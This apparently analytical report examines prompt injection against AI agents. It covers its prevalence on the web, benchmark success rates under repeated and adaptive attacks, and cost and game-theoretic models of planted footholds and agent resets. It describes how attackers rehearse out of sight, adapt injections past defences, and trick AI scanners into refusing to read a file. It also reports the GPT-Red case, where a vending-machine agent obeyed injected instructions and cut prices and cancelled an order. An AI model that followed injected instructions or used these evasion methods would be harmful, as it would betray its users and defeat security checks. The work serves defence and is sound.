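| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
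| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these people were trying to keep AI systems away from their content. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the injections on their own sites. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine asked the model to reveal its system prompt and four asked for secrets.

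There is no separate category for attempts to change an agent's memory or permissions. The closest is "model self-modification", a subdivision of disruption with 263 cases on 28 hosts. The search could also have missed memory attacks like those in Microsoft's study, because a request to remember a company doesn't need to include an instruction to ignore anything, and Microsoft's examples were in links to AI assistants.

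The injected pages tend to last, so their injections can keep reaching agents that retrieve them. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection at that time.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each presented in four formats. Closed-source models, such as GPT, followed the injected instruction in five of 800 trials, or 0.6 per cent. Small open models did so in 4.2 per cent of trials overall and 8 per cent when they received the page as plain text.

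These rates suggest that the injections already on the web are mostly weak. They do not measure what a capable attacker could achieve, because most of the people who wrote the injections were not trying to take over an agent. The models also only had to write a summary, whereas the agents in the planted-memory tests had tools and continued into later sessions.

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026 in *AI threats in the wild*. It searched for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to classify the pages it found, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts at promotion, or efforts to keep agents away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but thought many of these were experiments by individual site owners. It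 did not see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The same post reports that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies between two and three billion pages a month. The figure is some evidence of growing interest in prompt injection, but it does not measure successful attacks or footholds. According to Khodayari and colleagues, neither Google's study nor Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on injections seen in the company's own internet data, estimates how common injections are on the web.

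### Why so few confirmed victims?

Researchers have repeatedly planted memories and changed settings in commercial products, but there are few confirmed victims. One possible reason is that attackers have easier methods. The malicious skills in MalSkillBench mostly installed ordinary malware, which can steal passwords directly and does not depend on manipulating a model each time.

Guo and colleagues also found ordinary malicious code easier to produce than working prompt injections. They generated new malicious skills, ran them in a coding agent and kept those that passed a check. The pass rate was 94.5 per cent for skills with malicious code and 75.8 per cent for those that relied on prompt injection. The real gap in success is probably wider, because an injection also passed if the agent recognised and refused it.

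But this explanation applies best to attackers who can get someone to install a package or a skill. For an attacker who can only send an email or publish a web page, prompt injection may be the easiest method.

Footholds may also exist unnoticed. Tenable says there is no widely used monitoring for the hooks it found. Microsoft points out that users may not realise an assistant's memory has changed, or know how to check it. A planted preference can look like an ordinary one, and a biased recommendation leaves the user with no obvious loss to investigate.

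Security tools can miss these attacks too. In MalSkillBench, the best scanner made for skills detected 98.4 per cent of malicious-code samples but did far worse on prompt injection and attacks on the agent's controls. Tenable found that one malicious package contained requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read the rest of the file. A security team that treated the refusal as a clean result would miss the malware.

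The way Guo and colleagues collected real malicious skills weakens the evidence for easier routes. They started from public reports and then looked for related skills, so they were less likely to include attacks that nobody had noticed, which are the ones scanners detect poorly. But poor detection shows only that hidden footholds are possible. If attackers commonly used them to steal money, some victims should have noticed the losses, even if they did not know the cause.

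The third explanation is that attackers have had too little to gain. Google says they weigh the benefits of an attack against the resources it takes, and that injection used to be difficult while compromised AI systems were often unreliable at carrying out malicious actions. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work. The marketing links fit this reasoning because a company can add one with a free tool, and a small chance of future recommendations may be worth that effort even if most assistants ignore the request.

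For coding agents, the best-supported explanation is that attackers have easier routes, since criminals in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign created footholds with ordinary malware. For the memories of consumer assistants, it is much harder to tell whether attacks bring poor returns or are poorly detected. Microsoft examined links, Google and Khodayari's team examined web pages, and Snyk examined skills. None of them checked a sample of real users' stored memories, where a planted preference could remain after its source had disappeared.

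## How much do repeated attempts help the attacker?

Repeated attempts help the attacker a lot, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. In a November 2025 benchmark, a single injection succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in about one case in twenty, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded in nearly two cases in three. Newer models do much better on such tests, but most of the tests replay a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can revise an attack after each failure may succeed far more often.

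An attacker who wants a foothold has a particular reason to keep trying, since one success may be enough. Most published tests measure immediate harms, such as leaked data or unwanted payments, so their success rates don't cover the later stages that a planted memory has to pass.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and k the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

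1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier example, where one email in fifty succeeds, p is 0.02. Fifty emails then give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs about 150 for a 95 per cent chance.

The table compares the formula's predictions with published test results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic lists a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use in that model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The other figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). "Predicted" is the percentage of test cases in which the formula gives at least one success.

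| Model and test | Success per attempt (%) | Attempts per case | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8 | 200 | 100 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (July 2026) | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (July 2026) | 0.56 | 200 | 67 | 32.5 |
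| Claude Opus 5, computer use (July 2026) | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64 | 10 | 23 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan (September 2026) | 0.4 | 15 | 6 | 4.8 |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate in every row, by anything from a little to a factor of nine. For Opus 4.6, it predicts a practically certain break-in, yet about a fifth of the cases survived 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the measured success rate fell to 57.1 per cent. The rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 break-ins out of 14 cases, the size of the computer-use test in Anthropic's later cards.

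### Why the formula predicts too much

The formula uses the same value of p for every test case, but some cases are much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy cases, where further successes add nothing to the count, while attempts on the hard cases keep failing.

Opus 5's computer-use test, in which the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, is an extreme example of uneven success across cases. Anthropic reports 200 attempts on each of 14 cases, or 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same case. The success rate in that case was about 7.5 per cent, which makes at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain. If all 14 cases had been equally difficult, 15 successes would probably have been spread over about nine of them.

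More generally, let p_i be the success rate in case i and n the number of cases. The share of cases broken after k attempts is then the average

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

This average can't exceed the formula's result for the mean success rate, provided that the attacker's chance in each case stays the same from one attempt to the next. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so very easy cases add less to the average than their high success rates would suggest.

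A modest difference in difficulty between cases is enough to explain the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of the cases, and no chance in the other 37 per cent. The average success rate would then be 4.7 per cent, and the attacker would break 34 per cent of cases within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred, which is almost exactly what the benchmark found. This model fits two adjustable numbers to three measurements, so it doesn't prove that the cases divide in this way. A hundred attempts also couldn't distinguish a case where attacks never succeed from one where they succeed once in ten thousand attempts.

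Because targets differ in difficulty, an attacker also does better to move on after repeated failures than to keep trying the same target. In the same example, an attacker who has failed 20 times against one target can be about 74 per cent sure that it will never be compromised, up from 37 per cent at the start. A hundred attempts on one target succeed 63 per cent of the time, but one attempt on each of a hundred unrelated targets would succeed at least once 99 per cent of the time.

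But real targets are often related. If the attacker sends the same email to a thousand users of one product, the same model and harness process every copy, so the attack may work on many of them or on hardly any.

A hundred attempts at an average success rate of 4.7 per cent yield 4.7 successes on average, whether or not the targets are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, however, more of those successes fall on the same targets. This makes little difference to an attacker who steals one invoice at a time, but it hurts one who wants footholds in as many agents as possible, because a second success against an already compromised agent adds little.

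### How the newest models compare

By mid-2026 Claude models had scored so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting their scores on it. The replacement covers coding, computer use and other tools, and each attack aims at irreversible harm, such as destroying data or sending money. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

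The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to write injections that worked on leading models. Gray Swan then kept the injections that transferred well from one model to another. The version in Anthropic's July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the version in its September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

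| Model | July 2026 version (%) | September 2026 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 | – |

Within each version, the newer Claude models generally did better. Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly in computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and never with other tools.

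Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two versions, although the model was the same. The most likely cause is the new scenarios and attacks. A change in the test conditions may also have contributed. In September, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content could pass a request to an older model, as it does in Anthropic's products. But Anthropic found that this did not make Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 easier to attack on this benchmark.

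Anthropic published these comparisons, and its own models come out on top. Claude was at a disadvantage in one respect, because Gray Swan tested it without Anthropic's dedicated injection defences, while rival models may have had some in place. In the September version, Anthropic left out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but each remaining model faced only attacks written for other models. All of them may therefore look safer than they are, since a real attacker can write an attack for the model the victim uses.

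Later releases appear to continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports improvement in a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as well.

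OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections and 99.99 per cent of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the indirect figure is a rate per attempt, 2.87 per cent of attempts succeed, and fifteen attempts would succeed in at most 35 per cent of cases. The share would probably be far lower if difficulty varies between cases as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

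### FrontierBreach and the meaning of "k=5"

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, covers more of the current models. PromptArmor sells defences against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. *FrontierBreach* takes long office tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers had discovered. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

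The table gives the attack success rate for ten of the 22 models, with PromptArmor's 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4 | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0 | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2 | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | ±6.7 |
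| Grok 4.7 | 33.3 | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0 | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4 | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard's note "k=5" could mean that PromptArmor ran every test case five times and counted each run separately, or that a case counts as broken if any of five attempts succeeds. The scores fit either reading. All 22 are whole multiples of 1/210, which could come from 42 cases with five separately counted runs each or from 210 cases with one combined result each.

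If PromptArmor counted each run separately, a single attempt on GPT-6 Astra succeeds 7.6 per cent of the time. If it combined five attempts, the rate for a single attempt could be as low as 1.6 per cent. Because the counting method is unclear and the tasks differ, PromptArmor's scores can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's rates for 15 attempts.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon did clearly better than Fable 5.2, but the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap so much that their order could easily be due to chance. Most developers' newer models improved on their older ones. Grok's score, for example, fell from 91.4 per cent in version 4.5 to 33.3 per cent in version 4.7. Kimi's score got worse, however, rising from 31.4 per cent for K3 to 50.0 per cent for K3.1 Pro.

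### Attackers who learn from failure

Training a model to resist a fixed set of attacks improves its score on that set, even if a slightly different attack would still work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic cites that paper and warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

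Anthropic's coding tests illustrate this best. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

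The table shows how both versions did against models that reason at length before acting. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes added, which inspect the result of each tool call and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
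|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts against Opus 5, up from 2.68 per cent for the earlier Shade. The scenarios were the same, so the increase came mainly from the attacker. Opus 5 had resisted the earlier Shade better than either Fable model, but it was the easiest of the four models for the stronger one to attack. On computer use, the success rate against Opus 5 was only 0.18 per cent in the September card. But Anthropic reports results for the stronger Shade only on coding, so that low rate may partly reflect a weaker attacker.

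The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but Shade still broke every scenario at least once. This kind of defence works well against an attacker who has only one chance, while giving very little protection against one who can try 200 times unnoticed.

Fable 5.1's results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. The filter for dangerous content sent about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger Shade's successful attacks came from those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted the rest, because the filter didn't choose requests at random and may have diverted the most effective attacks. The successful attacks still matter to users, because the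 system they use includes the older model.

Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. The 90.93 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen to an ordinary user, but it is strong evidence that a low score against one attacker does little to predict the score against another.

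Anthropic's best browsing result calls for similar caution. It came from Fable 5.1 with auto mode, which combines the probes with a filter on the agent's actions. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that auto mode in Claude Code had an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent in a test Anthropic commissioned, but roughly 60 to 80 per cent in a small targeted test by Johann Rehberger.

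### Rehearsing out of sight

An attacker can also avoid the risk of detection by practising away from the victim, on the same product the victim uses. Anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant or install a coding agent. The attacker may need a hundred attempts to find an injection that works, but the victim sees only the last one, so a defender who watches for a series of failed attempts may never see it.

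OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It revised its attacks there, then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

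The simulation closely matched the real system, an advantage outsiders won't always have. A company's custom agent, with private tools and instructions, is much harder to copy than a product on general sale. Practising on a hosted service also leaves traces that the provider could notice, even if the victim could not. An attacker can avoid leaving these traces by practising on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

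Automated attackers can also outperform people. On a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13 per cent. Part of that gap may come from persistence rather than skill, because software can keep trying for much longer than a person. Revising an attack does not always work, however: IterInject's automated attacker never fully achieved a lasting change.

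Defenders can use the same method. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10 per cent of the time.

But attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the model scored 33.3 per cent on FrontierBreach. Those tests use indirect injections, which probably explains part of the difference. The attacks also came from people and software that had no part in the model's training, as real attacks would.

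## When does lasting access make an attack worth its cost?

Lasting access is profitable when the attacker earns more from a foothold over its life than they spend planting it. The expected return is proportional to both the attack's success rate and its dwell time, which is how long the foothold survives, so dwell time can matter as much as the success rate. Simple models give break-even points for both. However, none of the tests of planted memories measured dwell time on real users' agents, so these break-even points can't yet show whether today's attacks make money.

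### What a foothold has to earn

Suppose an attacker sends an injection to N agents. Let s be the chance that one attempt plants a foothold, F the average value of a foothold to the attacker, C the cost of developing the attack, and c the cost of delivering it to one more target. The attack pays when

N × s × F > C + N × c

which is the same as N × (sF − c) > C. Each attempt must therefore bring in more than it costs to deliver, and there must be enough targets for these small profits to cover the development cost. If sF is less than c, a larger campaign only loses more money.

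Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues express the first requirement as a target for the defence in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026). If a successful attack is worth b and each attempt costs c, attacking stops being profitable once the defence blocks more than 1 − c/b of attempts. That target is very high when attempts are cheap. If an attacker spends one cent per email to plant footholds worth $5 each, the defence has to block more than 99.8 per cent of the emails.

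The value F depends on what happens after planting. Let v be the value of one activation, r the chance that the foothold activates in any given session, and h the chance that it ends after any given session, because someone removes it or it stops working. The foothold is present in the first later session, in the second with probability 1 − h, in the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Its expected value is

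F = v × r × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …] = v × r / h

Here 1/h is the average dwell time in sessions. (If the foothold could also disappear before the first later session, the result would be slightly lower, at v × r × (1 − h) / h.) One attempt is then worth s × v × r / h on average, so doubling the dwell time raises this value as much as doubling the success rate.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose r is 0.05, so that the foothold activates in one session in twenty. This is close to MemoryDojo's figure of 5.3 per cent of later tasks for Memora with a long history, although that figure also includes runs in which the planting failed. The attacker can then expect five activations if h is 0.01, but only 0.25 if h is 0.2.

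Suppose each activation is worth $1, one email in fifty gives the attacker lasting access, each email costs one cent to deliver, and the attack cost $1,000 to develop.

| Chance of removal per session | Average dwell time (sessions) | Expected activations | Return per email (cents) | Emails needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 10 | about 11,100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 100,000 |
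| 0.10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | never |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | never |

Raising the chance of removal from 1% to 20% cuts the attacker's return by a factor of twenty. To get the same reduction by blocking emails, the defender would have to lower the attacker's success rate from 2% to 0.1%.

The attacker could instead use the email to steal one invoice immediately, without planting a foothold. At the same success rate, this would earn two cents per email, as much as a foothold that lasts 20 sessions. If planting and stealing are equally likely to succeed, a foothold therefore earns more only when r is greater than h, meaning that in any session it is more likely to activate than to disappear.

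Planting a foothold may well be harder than stealing, as the IterInject tests suggested. If the foothold is expected to activate five times, planting could succeed a fifth as often as stealing and still earn the same. An attacker can also attempt both with one injection, and anything the foothold earns is then extra.

Some goals need only one activation. An attacker who steals a password or private key, for example, can then log in directly without the agent. The chance of at least one activation before removal is r / (r + h − rh), which is 84 per cent when h is 0.01 and 21 per cent when h is 0.2. The dwell time is twenty times as long in the first case, but the return is only four times as large.

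In the model, activation and removal are unrelated, but an activation can also reveal the foothold. If a share q of activations leads the user to find and delete it, the chance of removal rises to roughly h + rq. The expected number of activations is then r / (h + rq), which cannot exceed 1/q. If one activation in ten leads to removal, the attacker gets at most ten on average, even if the foothold is never found between activations. Lasting access therefore suits goals with little visible effect, such as copying invoices, better than goals that leave money missing from an account.

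### What an attack costs to prepare and deliver

An attacker can divide the cost between development and delivery in different ways, for example by training an attacking model once and reusing it. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. The attacking model could query the defended model and see its replies, but not its internal workings. It was trained on 100 examples from a single set of questions about supplied documents.

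The researchers then tested the trained model on 13 benchmarks, allowing it ten candidate injections per case. It had higher success rates than all seven methods they compared it with. Some, such as TAP and PAIR, use a language model to search for a working injection. This needs little preparation, but the attacker must repeat the search for each target. Training takes more work at first, but each further injection then takes little, so training becomes the better choice once there are enough targets.

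Searching for an injection that works can still be affordable. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a small open model rewrites an injection using ten strategies. If none of the versions works, the model revises them according to whether the defence detected the injection or the target ignored it. The number of queries has a fixed limit. With five versions per strategy and five rounds of revision, for example, the attack would send the target at most 150 queries.

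The table gives average results over 13 datasets for an undefended model and four of the eight defences. "Usefulness" is the model's average score on normal tasks when there is no attack.

| Defence | Usefulness (%) | Fixed template: success (%) | Adaptive attack: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4 | 86 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22 | 79 |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7 | 21 |
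| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Adapting the injection raised its success rate against PISanitizer from 4 to 86 per cent. In the cost model, that multiplies the return on each target by about 21, so an attacker could afford to spend much more on preparation. SecAlign++ cut the adaptive attack's success rate to about a fifth of its undefended level, but also made the model about a fifth less useful. Attention Tracker stopped almost everything but made the model nearly useless.

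These success rates can't be used for s in the worked example because the target was a small open model that answered questions about documents and had no memory to poison, and the attacker could try repeatedly and see the results. The experiments are better evidence about costs. The attacking models in both studies have about four billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the price of computing equipment is unlikely to deter anyone. Skilled labour and accounts for sending messages probably cost more, and the risk of exposure is probably a stronger deterrent.

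### How often would a defender have to reset the agent?

A defender can limit how long an attacker keeps access by returning the agent to a clean state on a schedule, without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of problem, deciding how often to reset, as a game of "stealthy takeover".

In FlipIt, two players compete for control of one resource, such as a computer, a password or, here, an agent's memory. Either player can take control at any time by making a move at a fixed cost. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's benefit is the share of time spent in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

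Suppose the defender resets the agent at a steady rate of d per session, so d = 0.05 means one reset every 20 sessions. The attacker also moves at a steady rate, a, which is no higher than d, and doesn't know when the resets happen. Each move costs the attacker as much as k sessions of control are worth.

The attacker's benefit follows in three steps:

1. The time between two resets is 1/d sessions. The attacker moves at most once in that interval, with probability a/d.
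2. The move is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker keeps control for half of it.
3. The attacker therefore controls the agent for a share a/(2d) of the time, and pays k × a for doing so.

The benefit is

a/(2d) − k × a = a × [1/(2d) − k]

which is positive only if d is less than 1/(2k). The defender can thus make the attack unprofitable by resetting the agent at intervals shorter than 2k sessions. Moving faster than the defender doesn't help the attacker above that rate, because a second move in the same interval costs as much as the first and adds less control. The best choice for an attacker who gets no information about the resets is then not to play.

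FlipIt assumes that every move succeeds, but in the worked example only one email in fifty does. A foothold therefore takes fifty emails on average, which cost 50 cents. It earns five cents per session ($1 × 0.05), so k is ten sessions, and resets have to come more often than every 20 sessions. This agrees with the table, because a foothold planted at a random point in a 20-session interval lasts ten sessions on average, which is the dwell time at which an email breaks even.

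The defender has to reset the agent much more often when attacks are cheap. If an email cost a tenth of a cent, k would be one session, and the defender would have to reset the agent more often than every two sessions.

The result also depends on the attacker not knowing when resets happen. An attacker who can see them will move immediately after each one and control the agent for almost the whole interval. The benefit is then 1 − k × d, so the defender needs a reset rate above 1/k, twice as high as before. In the paper's example, an attacker notices a password change when the stolen password stops working. Similarly, an attacker controlling an agent remotely can detect a reset when the agent stops fetching its orders.

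Below that rate, predictable resets do very little to stop such an attacker, and random timing works much better. In the worked example, if the defender resets the agent every 20 sessions, an attacker who sees the resets and can replant the foothold quickly has control almost all the time. If the resets are random with the same average interval, the formulas in the paper imply that the attacker's best response gives control about 48 per cent of the time. Driving this attacker out completely still requires a rate of 1/k, even with random timing.

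Whether frequent resets are worthwhile depends on what they cost the defender. If the attacker and defender both move at steady rates and each chooses the best response to the other, the one with the higher cost per move gets no net benefit. A defender who commits to a rate in advance can do better. The defender's best policy is then to drive the attacker out, as long as the attacker's cost per move is at least about 54 per cent of the defender's. Each cost is measured relative to what control is worth to that player, so the relative cost of a reset is low for a firm that would lose a great deal from a compromise.

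For this reason, van Dijk and colleagues recommend designing systems that take very little effort to reset. They suggest virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can rebuild from a clean copy. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to such machines and to password changes. An agent's working context already resets at the end of each session with no extra effort. Clearing its memory is more disruptive because it deletes the user's real preferences and notes along with anything the attacker planted.

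Two of FlipIt's assumptions fit agents badly. It assumes that the attacker wants continuing control, which van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from a "one-time mission", such as stealing one password. It also has only one resource, whereas real systems usually have several, as Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) point out in *FlipThem*. An attacker may have changed an agent's memory, instruction files and permission settings, and clearing only the memory would leave the other changes in place.

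### Finding weaknesses first, repairing damage quickly

A defender can also look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider how much to spend on this and how much on faster repair. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds. Here the defender chooses m, the rate at which testing finds and fixes a weakness before anyone uses it, and u, the rate of repair after a successful compromise. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort, e, to put into searching for the weakness.

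Let g be the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, w the cost of each unit, and V the value of access per unit of time. The attacker finds the weakness first with probability ge / (ge + m) and then keeps access for 1/u on average. The expected payoff is

(V/u) × ge / (ge + m) − w × e

The first small amount of effort brings in V × g / (m × u) per unit and costs w per unit. Each further unit brings in less. If the first isn't worthwhile, none is, so the attacker gives up when

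m × u ≥ V × g / w

The two rates multiply, so doubling the speed of repair deters the attacker as much as doubling the rate of discovery. Fast repair reduces the value of a successful attack, so it can make up for some of what prevention misses.

In the paper's illustrative example, the right-hand side equals 4 and both rates start at 1. At those rates, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter the attack.

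Faster repair can also reduce the time under compromise without making compromises rarer. In a case where effort costs the attacker only a quarter as much, the chance of compromise is 58 per cent whether the defender's best plan spends on discovery alone or on both discovery and faster repair. But adding faster repair cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units. A company that counted only successful attacks would miss this improvement.

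Deterring attacks can cost the defender more than it saves. In the main example, where the defender loses 8 for each unit of time under compromise, deterrence is worthwhile only if raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than 1, or raising the repair rate by one unit costs no more than 0.25. If both cost more than that, the defender does better to accept some successful attacks.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these values to illustrate the model and did not fit them to data on real attacks. They also assume the attacker can see how good the defence is. Someone sending emails to strangers' agents usually can't tell, and may attack even when the expected return is negative.

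### Why many workable attacks don't pay

All of these models take the value of access as given. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that security researchers often overestimate this value, because turning access into money is "a lot harder than it looks". An attack makes sense for a criminal only if the average gain over all attempts, counting failures, exceeds all the costs combined, including those of finding suitable victims and collecting the money.

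Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into money because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to fail, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. A copied invoice is even harder to turn into money. The attacker would have to sell it, or use it to trick a customer into paying a mule's account.

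Herley also reports what criminals paid for lasting access, about $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents for control of an entire machine. If a foothold in an agent sold for the same amount and one email in fifty planted one, each email would bring in 0.2 to 0.36 cents, well below the one-cent delivery cost in the worked example. The price comes from a 2011 study and applies to ordinary computers sold in bulk, so an agent that pays a company's bills could be worth much more. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that every foothold is valuable.

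The attacker must also find the valuable agents. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs very little more, as with spam. Attacks that need work on each victim are not scalable, so the attacker has to choose targets well. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable. The attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest.

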